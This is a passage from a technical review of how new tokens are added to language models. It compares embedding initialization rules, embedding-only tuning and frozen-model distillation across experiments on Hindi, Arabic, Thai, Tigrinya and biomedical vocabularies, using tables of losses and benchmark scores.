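The paper's experiments are more informative about this than its theorems. In one, the team gave an unused special token in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the meaning of multiplication, with training examples such as 20, the new token, 26 and an equals sign, followed by 520. Embedding tuning changed only the token's 3,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning changed the whole model. These are the accuracies after 1,000 examples:

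| Training | New operator | Ordinary multiplication sign | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Embedding only | 81.4% | 63.7% | 100% |

After full fine-tuning, the model mostly answered addition problems with the product.

The second operand, 26, comes right after the new operator, and the answer comes only after the equals sign. A first-order Markov row for the operator would list the numbers that might come next, so it would look the same for multiplication and addition. The model gets the answer right because later positions attend back to the operator. The result therefore doesn't support the first-order theory, but it is good evidence of functional composition, because the frozen layers could already multiply and one new vector was enough to trigger multiplication.

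The evidence for sparse composition is weaker. The base model scored between 58.4 and 65.2 percent with four existing ways of writing multiplication, and combining their answers gave 73.2 percent. Pethkar and colleagues infer that the new embedding is a sparse mixture of such expressions, but they report no coefficients, and the new embedding's 81.4 percent is well above the combined score too. Training may simply have found a vector that works better than any existing symbol for this prompt format. One check would be to fit both the learned vector and a random vector with a few old embeddings and compare the fits.

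In another test, the team replaced familiar words such as "broccoli" with 100 invented ones and trained seven models on 1,000 sentences. Embedding tuning gave the lowest test loss in six of the seven. In a separate run with 3,000 sentences, Llama-3.2-1B's loss approached its loss on the original sentences. But the model's existing embedding for "broccoli" is already nearly ideal for the invented word that replaces it, so this tests whether training can find a meaning the model already has.

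The paper also reports zero forgetting. For text made only of old tokens, the hidden states stay exactly the same, but the method also trains new output rows, which take some probability from the old tokens. In the tests with invented words, this effect was too small to show at two decimal places. In the tests on Spanish, German and Arabic, the models' English loss sometimes fell, by as much as 0.15. Adding terms to the softmax denominator can only raise the loss on old tokens, so the paper's suggestion that learning a related language may have helped can't be the whole explanation. Either the English test text contained some of the new tokens or training changed something else.

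### How far added vectors can steer a frozen model

Research on prompting has examined the limits of this kind of steering. In soft prompting, developers place trained vectors that correspond to no real token in front of the text. Prefix-tuning does the same at every attention layer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived what one such vector, at position 0, does to an attention head. If $\alpha_{ij}$ are the original attention weights and $a_i$ the original output at position $i$, the new ones are

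$$\alpha'_{ij} = (1-\alpha'_{i0})\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad a'_i = \alpha'_{i0}\, v_0 + (1-\alpha'_{i0})\, a_i$$

As in Hewitt's analysis of output rows, one extra term in a softmax denominator scales everything else down equally. If "tomato" attended more to "salad" than to any other word in the text, it still does. The prefix only moves the head's output towards a fixed vector $v_0$, by an amount that depends on the text. From the second layer on, the hidden states are different, so attention between words can change, but the matrices that compute queries and keys stay the same.

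To see whether this matters, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, while a one-vector prefix achieved 0 percent. They also trained a model on four tasks: sorting in either direction, and adding one or two to each number. The input did not indicate which task applied, but a one-vector prefix could select any of them with at least 90 percent accuracy. In a deeper model, a longer prefix could combine two of these skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93 percent accuracy, but it reached only 1 percent on a task that required counting repeated numbers. Training small added matrices, with no more parameters than a 12-vector prefix, achieved 92 percent accuracy on the counting task.

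The first version of the paper, from October 2023, called prefix-tuning "strictly" less expressive than full fine-tuning, but the April 2024 revision weakened this to "potentially". Between the two versions, the same team proved that a single frozen attention head can approximate any sufficiently smooth function on a sphere, given a long enough prefix (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*). This seems to conflict with the original claim. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) reconciles the two results by explaining that the prefix stores the function's values and the head interpolates between them, without any change in how the text attends to itself.

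The 2024 construction needs specially designed weights that, according to the paper, ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce. It also needs very long prefixes, whereas a new token has a length of one. In the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on prefix length by about $10^{114}$, though the true requirement may be much lower. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends this work to frozen networks with random weights, again with a trade-off between the prompt's length and the network's width.

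Limits on short prompts are therefore more relevant here. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang and Chauhan, 2023) constructs datasets that a given single layer cannot memorize with any prompt, however long. Meyer and colleagues proved that the number of arbitrary input-output pairs a transformer of any depth can memorize through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Suppose the outputs must be accurate to 1 percent of the maximum vector length, and a change in the prompt can change the output by up to a million times as much. Their formula then implies that a single added vector can reach practically none of the possible target combinations for six or more one-token pairs. The proof relies on counting distinguishable prompts, so the same reasoning applies to a vector in the middle of a text.

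But the targets in that theorem are arbitrary, unlike those for a word like "palatable". If the layers already connect taste, food and approval, one vector can produce suitable behaviour in thousands of contexts without storing an answer for each. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction using Bayesian theory. It treats a prompt as evidence that conditions what the model learned in pretraining, and concludes that some tasks remain out of reach unless the weights change.

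### Where a new token differs from a prefix

A new token is weaker than a prefix in some respects. It has only one trainable input vector, while prefix-tuning trains several vectors at every layer. When *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) restricted training to the embedding layer, performance dropped significantly. A new token must also work in every sentence that contains it, whereas a developer can train a separate prefix for each task.

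In other respects, a new token can do more than a prefix. A prefix comes before the text, so in a model that attends only backwards, its hidden states don't depend on what follows. When "palatable" appears in the middle of a sentence, the query computed from its trainable embedding determines which earlier words it attends to. Its hidden state after the first layer can therefore already combine the new vector with the context, and later words attend to that combination.

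The formula for prefixes still partly applies. In the first layer, a new token can't change how later words divide their attention among the other words, apart from any effect of shifted positions. But it replaces its subtokens, so later words can no longer attend to the keys and values of "pal", "at" and "able". Petrov and colleagues caution that their results don't necessarily carry over to trained input vectors placed after the text, because the deeper hidden states of such vectors depend on what came before. They leave open whether such vectors can do more than a prefix, and the same question remains open for a new token in mid-sentence.

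## Training comparisons: how much the starting vector matters

Even if a single vector can make the existing layers treat "palatable" as one word, training still has to find that vector. A poor starting vector may only delay this, or it may leave the finished model worse. In August 2026, a team at NVIDIA published *Beyond Initialization Loss*, which compares more than 20 rules for choosing the starting vectors. The team added 25,600 Hindi tokens to Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

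### The Hindi experiment

Only 1,569 of the old tokens contain Devanagari characters, which Hindi uses. The new tokens reduce the average Hindi word from 1.95 tokens to 1.25. Nemotron's input and output embeddings are untied, so the team could choose them separately. The team then trained the whole model on equal parts of Hindi text and the model's earlier mix of English, code and science, using about 8.4 million tokens per step.

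The team measured the loss on other Hindi text before training and after 50 steps (0.42 billion tokens). The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A loss of 5.53 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.4 percent, and a loss of 2.72 corresponds to 6.6 percent.

| Starting rule | Loss at step 0 | Loss at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary mean, slight noise | 13.35 | 5.53 |
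| Mean of the old Hindi tokens, slight noise | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| Average of similar tokens, corrected by a small network | 12.20 | 3.66 |
| FOCUS, old Hindi tokens only | 7.55 | 3.28 |
| Five most similar tokens according to Google's Gemma | 8.10 | 3.22 |
| Longest subtoken only | 8.22 | 3.28 |
| Subtoken mean | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| Subtokens weighted by length | 7.22 | 2.82 |
| Subtoken mean, input norms calibrated | 7.37 | 2.75 |
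| Subtoken mean, input and output norms calibrated | 17.62 | 2.91 |
| Calibrated subtoken mean for input, length weights for output | 7.26 | 2.72 |

Starting new tokens at the vocabulary mean gives a higher initial loss on Hindi than assigning all 156,672 tokens the same probability, which would give a loss of 11.96. Hewitt's averaging bound accounts for most of this. The bound protects the model's English by limiting the probability of new tokens, but it also applies when a new token is correct. With all 25,600 new tokens at the mean, none can get a probability above 1/156,672, so the loss is at least 11.96 whenever the next token is a new one.

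The subtoken mean doesn't have this limit. In contexts where the first piece of a Hindi word would come next, the model already gives that piece a high logit. Part of that logit carries over to the new token because its vector is the average of its pieces' vectors.

### Weighting the subtokens

All the subtoken rules have the same form. If the old tokenizer splits a new token $\tau$ into $s_1, \dots, s_n$, its starting vector is

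$$e(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, e(s_i)$$

The subtoken mean uses uniform weights, $w_i = 1/n$. Length weighting uses

$$w_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

where $|s_i|$ is the number of characters in the subtoken. For "palatable", the uniform weights are 1/3 each, while the length weights are 3/9 for "pal", 2/9 for "at" and 4/9 for "able".

Using length weights for both matrices gave almost the same loss at step 50 as using uniform weights. With uniform weights and calibrated input norms, the loss was 2.753. Switching only the output matrix to length weights lowered it to 2.722, while switching only the input matrix raised it to 2.834. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a long piece is better than a short one at narrowing down which word should come next, whereas reading a word requires all its pieces.

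*AdaptiVocab* (2025) had already used different rules for input and output, based on position rather than length. Its input weights grow exponentially towards the last subtoken, because the model has to continue the text from there. Its output weights are largest for the first subtoken. The original model only had to give "pal" a high logit to begin writing "palatable", so an output row close to that of "pal" should score well in the same contexts. But a new token for another word beginning with "pal" would then score about equally well. The NVIDIA results include no position-based weights, so they don't show whether length or position is the better basis for weighting.

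The differences among the best rules are tiny. One variant weights each input subtoken by its similarity to the whole word, as measured by MuRIL, Google's language model for Indian languages. Combined with length weights for the output, it reached a loss of 2.724, against 2.722 for the best rule. The paper gives a single number for each rule, with no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much these losses would vary with a different order of training text. The gap of 2.7 between the vocabulary mean and the subtoken mean is too large to come from such variation, but a gap of 0.002 could easily come from it. Even the 0.03 gained from separate input and output rules needs repeated runs to confirm. The paper presents that gain as a practical hint and notes that the best rules grow more alike as training continues.

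### Matching the length of existing vectors

Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. Norm calibration restores the length:

$$e_{cal}(\tau) = \tilde{\mu}\,\frac{e(\tau)}{\lVert e(\tau) \rVert}$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}$ is the median norm of a group of old embeddings. Using it for the input vectors lowered the loss at step 50 from 2.81 to 2.75. The loss was nearly the same whether the team took the median over the old Hindi tokens (2.753) or over the whole vocabulary (2.758).

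Short input embeddings are probably a problem because they make up too little of the running sum passed to later layers, and calibration restores their usual share. The paper instead blames low logits and uneven gradients, but an input vector doesn't produce a logit directly, and calibration did harm on the output side.

On the output side, calibration raised the initial loss from 7.4 to 17.6, far worse than blind guessing. The paper attributes this to inflated logits. Output embeddings often share a common component, and this can explain how a correction of length does so much damage. Suppose each old output row is $c + d_i$, where $c$ is common to all rows and $d_i$ is particular to one token. The average of several rows is $c + \bar{d}$. Averaging leaves the common part at full size and shortens only the particular part. If calibration then stretches the vector by a factor $g$, the result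 is $gc + g\bar{d}$, which contains too much of the common part. The new token's logit is off by

$$(g-1)\, h \cdot c$$

compared with the old tokens. If the common part contributes 30 to every logit and $g$ is 1.3, the new token's logit is 9 too high, which multiplies its weight in the softmax by about 8,000. If the common part contributes -30, the weight is 8,000 times too small. The factor also differs from token to token, since a word with many dissimilar pieces needs more stretching, so some new tokens would outscore others for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. The loss alone doesn't reveal which of these errors dominated in Nemotron.

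### FOCUS and other similarity rules

Dobler and de Melo (2023) proposed FOCUS for models that receive a whole new tokenizer for one language. The method looks for old tokens with a meaning similar to the new token's, rather than using the new token's spelling. It needs an auxiliary set of embeddings that has vectors for both old and new tokens. Dobler and de Melo trained this set with fastText, a fast method for learning word vectors, on text split by the new tokenizer.

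For each new token, FOCUS computes the cosine similarity $c_o$ to every old token $o$ in the auxiliary space. It then turns the similarities into weights with sparsemax, which finds the closest set of non-negative weights that add up to one:

$$w = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - c \rVert^2, \qquad e_{new} = \sum_o w_o\, e_o$$

$\Delta$ is the set of all such weights. Sparsemax sets most weights to exactly zero. With three candidates whose similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the weights are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The final sum uses the model's own embeddings, so the auxiliary vectors only determine which old tokens to mix. Like any weighted average, the result can't change greedy decoding of old text.

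Dobler and de Melo tested FOCUS on XLM-R, a multilingual model that fills in hidden words. Before any training, the model's loss on German was 4.0 with FOCUS and 24.0 when they assigned the old embeddings to new tokens at random. After 12.8 billion tokens, FOCUS still had the lower loss, although they gave the random version 20 percent more training. FOCUS averaged 75.9 percent on a test of reasoning about sentence pairs, against 74.5 for the random version. When they added tokens to the old vocabulary instead of replacing it, the scores were closer, at 75.2 and 74.9 percent. They expected the effect of a starting vector to fade with longer training. They didn't compare FOCUS with the subtoken mean.

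The NVIDIA team made that comparison, but with a modified FOCUS. To simplify reproduction and reduce computation, they used ready-made Hindi fastText vectors instead of training new ones with the expanded tokenizer. Dobler and de Melo had tried a similar shortcut, and it raised XLM-R's initial loss from 4.0 to 4.3 in German and from 4.8 to 6.0 in Swahili. The NVIDIA version also divides every similarity by 0.05 before applying sparsemax, so any candidate whose similarity is at least 0.05 below the best gets no weight. In the example above, the first token gets all of it. This makes the method closer to copying one old token than to mixing several. The 3.28 in the table is therefore not a fair score for the original method.

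Still, other teams have also found FOCUS weak. Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2024), in *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, trained the auxiliary vectors as the original recipe requires. They added 100 tokens to Llama 2 7B for each of ten languages, using 30,000 sentences per language. After training, the subtoken mean gave lower perplexity than FOCUS in all ten languages (in Hindi, 6.4 against 8.9), and random vectors drawn around the vocabulary mean beat FOCUS in six. However, 30,000 sentences may be too few to train good fastText vectors. The translation scores also favored the subtoken mean less consistently. In Swahili, for example, FOCUS scored 18 and the subtoken mean 12. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B that trained only the embeddings, Mehta and colleagues found FOCUS consistently poor. The subtoken mean did best for languages in the Latin script, and vectors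 computed from the model's own hidden states did best for most others.

The available old tokens probably matter as much as the initialization method. XLM-R has 250,000 tokens from 100 languages, so a new German token usually has close matches among them. When Dobler and de Melo allowed only numbers, punctuation and spaces as candidates, the initial loss in German rose from 4.0 to 10.6. Nemotron has only 1,569 Hindi tokens with which to represent 25,600 new ones. Relying on similar meaning could also make synonyms hard for the model to distinguish. "Palatable" and "tasty", for example, could end up with nearly the same mix of old tokens, even though their subtokens differ.

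Another rule in the table uses the five most similar tokens according to the input embeddings of Gemma-2-27B. After 50 steps it was 0.05 ahead of FOCUS. But the team calibrated the input norms for this rule and not for FOCUS, and calibration alone improved the subtoken mean's result by 0.05. So the comparison doesn't show that neighbours chosen with Gemma's embeddings are better than those chosen with fastText.

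### Why the ranking changes within 50 steps

Using length weights for both matrices gave the lowest initial loss (7.22), but 50 steps later several other rules were ahead. Anchored FOCUS, the version restricted to Hindi candidates, began level with the subtoken mean and finished 0.47 behind. The rule with calibrated output norms began 10 points behind FOCUS and overtook it.

An initial loss combines errors that training can fix quickly with errors that it can't. If all the new logits are badly scaled, nearly every Hindi word in the training text pushes the model towards the same correction, and the layers can help by changing the hidden states. Training takes longer to supply missing information. If two words start with the same vector, training has to move each in its own direction.

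Copying only the longest subtoken to the input side, with uniform output weights and calibrated input norms, gave the lowest initial loss of all the input variants, 7.25, but the highest after 50 steps, 3.03. The initial loss was low because each copied vector pointed in exactly the same direction as an old one, so the layers could already process it. However, all new words with the same longest subtoken began with identical input vectors, which may have slowed learning. The paper doesn't test this explanation, though it would also account for the vocabulary mean's slow progress. The noise in the NVIDIA version is about 0.3 percent of the normal spread of embeddings, so the first layer receives practically the same input for all 25,600 new words.

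Such differences last because the learning rate is small. The team used an Adam-type optimizer, which moves each number by at most roughly the learning rate per step, however large the gradient. The peak rate was 0.00001, so 50 steps could change each number in a vector by about 0.0005. If the numbers in Nemotron's embeddings typically vary by 0.02, a common scale for such vectors, that is a fortieth of the normal spread, and covering the whole spread would take about 2,000 steps. The number of updates was the limit, so more text per step wouldn't help much. Each new token already appeared up to 8,000 times on average in those 50 steps.

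The team therefore recommends choosing a rule by running a trial of 50 training steps, less than 1 percent of a 7,000-step run. It reports that rankings were stable after step 50, but it gives later benchmark scores only for the vocabulary mean and the winning rule. Those two were so far apart at step 50 that a reversal was unlikely, so it is less clear whether a trial this short can rank rules with similar scores.

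### From 50 steps to 50 billion tokens

The vocabulary mean needed about 321 steps to reach the loss that the best rule had after 50. The gap on a benchmark lasted much longer. MILU-Hindi is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and understanding in Hindi, and these are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training step | Vocabulary mean | Best rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32.0 | 57.0 | 25.0 |
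| 1,500 | 50.2 | 60.7 | 10.5 |
| 2,500 | 54.5 | 61.8 | 7.3 |
| 3,000 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 6.5 |
| 3,500 | 56.4 | 62.8 | 6.4 |

At step 500, the model that started from the vocabulary mean scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers, although its loss had fallen below 2.72 long before. At step 3,500 it still hadn't reached the other model's step-500 score, so it was at least 3,000 steps, or 25 billion tokens, behind. The gap between their scores shrank quickly at first but hardly changed between steps 3,000 and 3,500.

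The team also reports a 7,000-step run for the best rule only, and describes it as roughly 50 billion tokens. The expanded model finished with 63.8 percent on MILU-Hindi, compared with 63.6 for the original Nemotron with its old tokenizer, and 74.4 on the English version, compared with 74.8. On 15 other tests in English, code, mathematics and other languages, the average fell by 0.3 points, and every difference was within about one standard error.

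The paper gives no score for the vocabulary mean at this point, so we can't tell from this run whether the remaining 6.4 points would have disappeared. Expanding the vocabulary hurt the model's Hindi performance even with a good start. At step 3,500 the best version was still slightly worse at Hindi than the original model, and the full run only brought it back to about the original's level. The expansion did improve efficiency, with the same Hindi text taking 36 percent fewer tokens and a test run finishing 24.5 percent sooner.

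### SambaLingo's smaller differences

Two years earlier, Csaki, Li and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *SambaLingo* that the starting vector makes little difference in the end. They added 25,000 tokens per language to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary and tested four starting rules in Hungarian, Arabic and Thai: random draws from a normal distribution, random draws from a uniform distribution, the vocabulary mean and the subtoken mean. They trained every parameter on a 3:1 mix of text in the new language and English.

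After 10 billion tokens, all four rules had similar training losses. The subtoken mean got there faster, and for that reason the team adopted it. These are the final translation scores, measured with chrF:

| Starting vectors | English to Arabic | Arabic to English | English to Hungarian | Hungarian to English | English to Thai | Thai to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, normal | 48.5 | 57.3 | 51.4 | 56.9 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
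| Random, uniform | 50.5 | 58.9 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 55.3 |
| Vocabulary mean | 50.5 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 56.9 | 52.9 | 55.4 |
| Subtoken mean | 50.9 | 59.6 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 53.3 | 55.4 |

The subtoken mean leads slightly in Arabic and Thai but not in Hungarian, and the scores within each column differ by at most 2.4 points. Mundra and colleagues also used Llama 2 7B, and found that random vectors reduced its translation scores to zero before training. Training on ten billion tokens reversed nearly all of that loss.

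The other benchmarks are less informative. On Arabic sentence-pair reasoning, all four versions scored between 33 and 35 percent, about what guessing among three answers would give. On a topic classification test in Thai, the vocabulary mean scored 60 percent and the subtoken mean 35. In Hungarian, normally distributed random vectors scored 50 percent and the subtoken mean 30. These differences don't track the losses and are more likely noise than an effect of the starting vectors. A benchmark this unstable could also hide a real difference of several points. The vocabulary mean finished with a higher perplexity in Hungarian, 1.76 against 1.65 for the other three, which doesn't quite fit the claim that all the rules converged.

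### Random vectors and means in Amharic and Tigrinya

A smaller experiment seems at first to support SambaLingo. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl, 2026) adds 30,000 tokens to XLM-R for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script. It compares random vectors with the vocabulary mean as starting vectors on one task, which is to find names in Tigrinya text. Accuracy here is the average over five runs, counting only words that the old tokenizer splits into more pieces than the new one or can't represent properly.

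The original model reached 94.6 percent accuracy. Expanding the vocabulary lowered this to 87.0 percent when the new tokens started with random vectors and 87.6 percent when they started with the vocabulary mean. Continued pre-training on Amharic and Tigrinya text then raised accuracy to 95.7 percent, a gain of about 8 points, compared with 0.6 from using the mean instead of random vectors.

But this comparison measures the effect of the starting vector only before continued pre-training. Both scores around 87 come from models that had only a short round of training on the task itself. The team then continued pre-training only the version that began at the mean, so a random start might have ended up equal to it or well behind. As Teklehaymanot and colleagues point out, the 8 points also include whatever the model gained from training on more Tigrinya, because they didn't train the original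 model on the same text.

The small difference between the two starts isn't surprising. Like the RoBERTa tests by Mundra and colleagues, the task doesn't use the new output rows, where the mean has its main advantage. On the input side, neither start contains information about which word the new token represents. The experiment doesn't include a rule based on subtokens, which would have been a more interesting test.

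Even after continued pre-training, the finished model was worse than the original at finding answers in a passage. Exact matches fell from 41.5 to 32.6 percent in Amharic and from 13.4 to 2.4 percent in Tigrinya, though the Tigrinya test had only 67 questions.

Differences were larger in *LGSE* (Teklehaymanot, Fazlija and Nejdl, 2026), which studied the same two languages with XLM-R's layers frozen and only the embeddings trained. Its method builds starting vectors from morphemes, the meaningful parts of a word, such as a stem or an ending. After training, the F1 score for finding names in Tigrinya was 70.3 with random starting vectors, 77.5 with FOCUS and 79.0 with morphemes. With frozen layers, only the embeddings could make up for a bad start. The method also penalizes moving a new vector away from its starting value. If the other versions had the same penalty, as the paper's description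 of identical settings suggests, it held the random vectors close to where they began and would explain some of the lasting difference.

### Delay or lasting loss

NVIDIA's and SambaLingo's results both fit the idea that a good starting vector speeds up learning. If all starting vectors eventually lead to the same result, the amount of training text doesn't explain why NVIDIA's had not yet done so. By step 3,500, NVIDIA's models had read about 29 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as SambaLingo's, and the vocabulary mean was still 6.4 points behind.

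The difference in learning rate is a better explanation. Csaki and colleagues list a peak rate of 0.0001, ten times that of *Beyond Initialization Loss*, and at their batch size, 10 billion tokens take about 2,400 steps. Assuming the optimizers are similar, each number in a new vector could move by up to 0.24 over that run, compared with 0.035 over 3,500 steps in *Beyond Initialization Loss*. Both teams lowered the rate during training, so the true limits are smaller, but SambaLingo's vectors could still move several times as far from a bad starting point. The drawback of a higher rate is that it also changes the old embeddings and the layers faster.

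The two models also differed in how much of the target language they had learned before the expansion. Nemotron already scored 63.6 percent on the Hindi test, and the best expanded version ended at nearly the same score. Most of its training seems to have gone into connecting the new tokens to abilities that the layers already had, and a starting vector made from the old subtokens makes that much easier. Llama 2 had much less ability in Arabic and Thai. When Yamaguchi and colleagues tested it without examples or extra training, its translations from English scored 8 out of 100 in Arabic and 6 in Thai. SambaLingo's models therefore had to learn most of their Arabic and Thai from the new text, whatever vectors they started with. Llama 2 also split Thai words into 4.8 tokens on average, often single characters or bytes, and averaging the vectors of such fragments gives little information about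 the word.

If the learning rate is responsible, the vocabulary mean should catch up when Nemotron is trained at ten times the rate. If prior knowledge is responsible, the gap should be small for a language that Nemotron barely knows, even at NVIDIA's low rate. Neither team ran those tests, and without a score for the vocabulary mean at step 7,000, it's unclear whether the remaining 6.4-point gap would eventually close.

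## Frozen-model tests: how well existing layers read a new vector

NVIDIA and the SambaLingo team trained the layers together with the new vectors, so a better score could mean that the vector for "palatable" moved to where the layers could use it, that the layers changed to suit the vector, or both. Freezing every layer rules out changes in the layers. If two copies of a frozen model differ only in that vector, any difference in how they handle the word comes from the vector.

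Freezing the model also provides a target score for the new vector, which is the model's score on the same sentences with the word split into its old subtokens. This score reflects what the model learned about the word in pretraining. A new vector that matches it has lost nothing the test can detect. A lower score is harder to interpret, because training may have stopped at a poor vector or no single vector may be good enough.

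### Token Distillation

Dobler and colleagues use the old subtokens as a training target too. In ordinary distillation, developers train one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Token Distillation instead compares two runs of the same frozen model. For the sentence "The patient took palatable medication today", it works like this:

1. The model reads the sentence with "pal", "at" and "able" as separate tokens. The program stores the hidden states after a chosen layer, normally the last.
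2. The model reads the sentence again with "palatable" as one token, whose input vector starts at the subtoken mean.
3. The program pairs up the words after the new token. "Medication" is the seventh token in the first run and the fifth in the second.
4. The program computes the squared difference between the paired hidden states, passes the gradient back through the frozen layers, and changes only the new vector.

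"The", "patient" and "took" play no part, because they come before the new token. Written as a formula, the method looks for the vector $e^*$ that solves

$$\min_{e^*} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{|M_s|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M_s}\left\lVert H^{(l)}_{e^*}(s_{new})_i - H^{(l)}(s_{old})_j\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is a snippet of text containing the word, $s_{new}$ and $s_{old}$ are its two tokenizations, $M_s$ is the set of paired positions, and $H^{(l)}$ gives the hidden states after layer $l$.

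The loss measures only how the word affects the text after it, so it trains directly for functional composition and doesn't require the new vector to resemble those of "pal", "at" or "able". The new vector is unlikely to match the effect of those three tokens exactly, because it occupies one position instead of three.

Each new token gets at most 25 snippets of 50 tokens each, or about 3.2 million tokens for 2,600 new words. Training took 8 to 12 minutes on a single H100 GPU, depending on the model. The snippets normally come from a collection of relevant text, but the model can also generate them when prompted with the word. Using generated snippets lowered the average score on biomedical tests only slightly, from 64.6 to 64.3.

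### The output row has no target

The original model has no single token for "palatable", so it has no output row or logit for the new output row to match. Developers have to train the new row by next-token prediction, choose it by another rule, or add the token as input only. For software that expects both an input row and an output row, Dobler and colleagues suggest setting the output row to zeros. Hewitt's analysis shows that a zero row is risky in a model like GPT-2 small.

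*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) gets a target for the output side by comparing the probabilities of whole stretches of text. If the original model gives "pal" a probability of 2 percent, then "at" 90 percent and "able" 95 percent, "palatable" has a probability of about 1.7 percent, and the expanded model should give the single token about the same. Since the three pieces might also begin a longer word, the method can multiply each model's probability by the probability that the word ends there. It then trains the expanded model to match the original's probability for the stretch and its probability for anything else.

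### Next-token training of the new vector alone

The main alternative is to freeze a trained language model except for the vectors of one new word, then train those vectors to predict the next word in a few sentences containing it. This method is older than the transformer models in these tests. Lampinen and McClelland (2017) used it in *One-shot and few-shot learning of word embeddings*, adapting the idea from Rumelhart and Todd (1993), who had taught a small network about a new input in the same way.

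Dobler and colleagues applied this to current models, using the same snippets as for distillation and starting from the subtoken mean. They also searched for the best learning rate for each method. Next-token training gets less information from a sentence than distillation does. Suppose the new token stands for "Messi" and a snippet reads "Messi is a football player". Next-token training rewards any vector that makes "is a football player" likely, and a vector for a generic footballer does that well. Distillation trains the new vector to reproduce the hidden states from the original run, which also contain what the model associates with Messi in particular.

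A second pass over the snippets supports this explanation. It raised the average biomedical score from 64.6 to 65.4 for distillation but left next-token training at 63.0. The second pass also gave next-token training more than the extra computation that distillation needs to run the original tokenization. The two-pass figures come from a single run per model.

### ZeTT, a network that predicts embeddings

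Both methods run a separate optimization for each set of new tokens. ZeTT, the method in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić, 2024), instead trains a hypernetwork, a second network that predicts embeddings for any token in one pass. To embed "palatable", it passes the old input embeddings of "pal", "at" and "able" through a few transformer layers of its own and produces an input vector and an output vector. The hypernetwork for Mistral-7B has 678 million parameters, about 9 percent of the model's size.

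To train it, the team builds a new tokenizer at every step. A program collects substrings from a pool of texts, adds random noise to their frequencies, and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the vocabulary. The hypernetwork predicts vectors for all of them, and the frozen language model uses these vectors to read a batch of text and predict the next tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|V_{old}\cap V_{new}|}\sum_{t \in V_{old}\cap V_{new}}\lVert \hat{e}_t - e_t\rVert$$

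The first term is the language model's prediction error when it uses the predicted vectors. The second penalizes the difference between the hypernetwork's vector $\hat{e}_t$ for a token that already existed and the original $e_t$. For the first 10,000 of its 200,000 training steps, the hypernetwork only learns to reproduce the old embeddings, because training sometimes diverged without this warm-up.

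ZeTT can replace a model's entire tokenizer, which is harder than adding a few thousand words. The table shows Mistral-7B's average scores after its tokenizer was replaced with GPT-2's for English tests and another developer's for programming tests. The last two columns show scores after the whole model was also trained on about 800 million tokens.

| Embeddings | English, frozen | Code, frozen | English, further training | Code, further training |
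|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 76.9 | 28.1 | 76.8 | 26.7 |
| FOCUS | 55.6 | 13.3 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| ZeTT | 73.0 | 23.2 | 74.9 | 27.6 |

Without any training of its layers, Mistral kept most of its ability with ZeTT's vectors, but it did less well in other languages. On a translated knowledge test, its accuracy fell from 51.6 to 43.7 percent in German and from 49.9 to 35.1 percent in Russian, while FOCUS scored about 26 to 27 percent.

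The experiments also show that a token's best vector depends on how the tokenizer uses it. When the team kept GPT-2's vocabulary but changed the rule for splitting text, the model's prediction error with its original embeddings rose from 0.930 to 1.005 bits per character. With the predicted vectors, it rose less, from 0.919 to 0.964. Vocabulary expansion can cause a milder form of this problem for old tokens. For example, "pal" appears in different contexts once "palatable" has its own token.

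Özeren, Liu and Schütze (2025), in *HYPEROFA*, trained a hypernetwork to convert multilingual word vectors into embeddings for RoBERTa and XLM-R. They expected a nonlinear network to improve on OFA, which uses weighted averages. It beat random vectors but did only about as well as OFA. After further training of RoBERTa, HYPEROFA scored 11.3 on one sentence-matching test, compared with 15.2 for OFA. They had trained the hypernetwork only to reproduce old embeddings, without using the language model's predictions in the loss. ZeTT's success may therefore come more from training through the frozen layers than from nonlinearity, though ZeTT and HYPEROFA used different models and tests.

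### Biomedical words

Dobler and colleagues compared the methods on eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. They added about 2,600 whole words per model, such as "furosemide" and "thyroidectomy", choosing words that appear repeatedly in the tests. They tested each model on multiple-choice medical questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. Separately, they had the models complete "The word ... is defined as" for each new token, and used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether the definition was correct.

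The random vectors follow a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the old embeddings in each dimension. All figures are percentages averaged over the eight models.

| Input vectors | Multiple choice | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Original subtokens | 66.5 | 95.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 0.1 |
| Next-token training, all embeddings | 59.8 | 33.3 |
| Subtoken mean | 60.8 | 18.6 |
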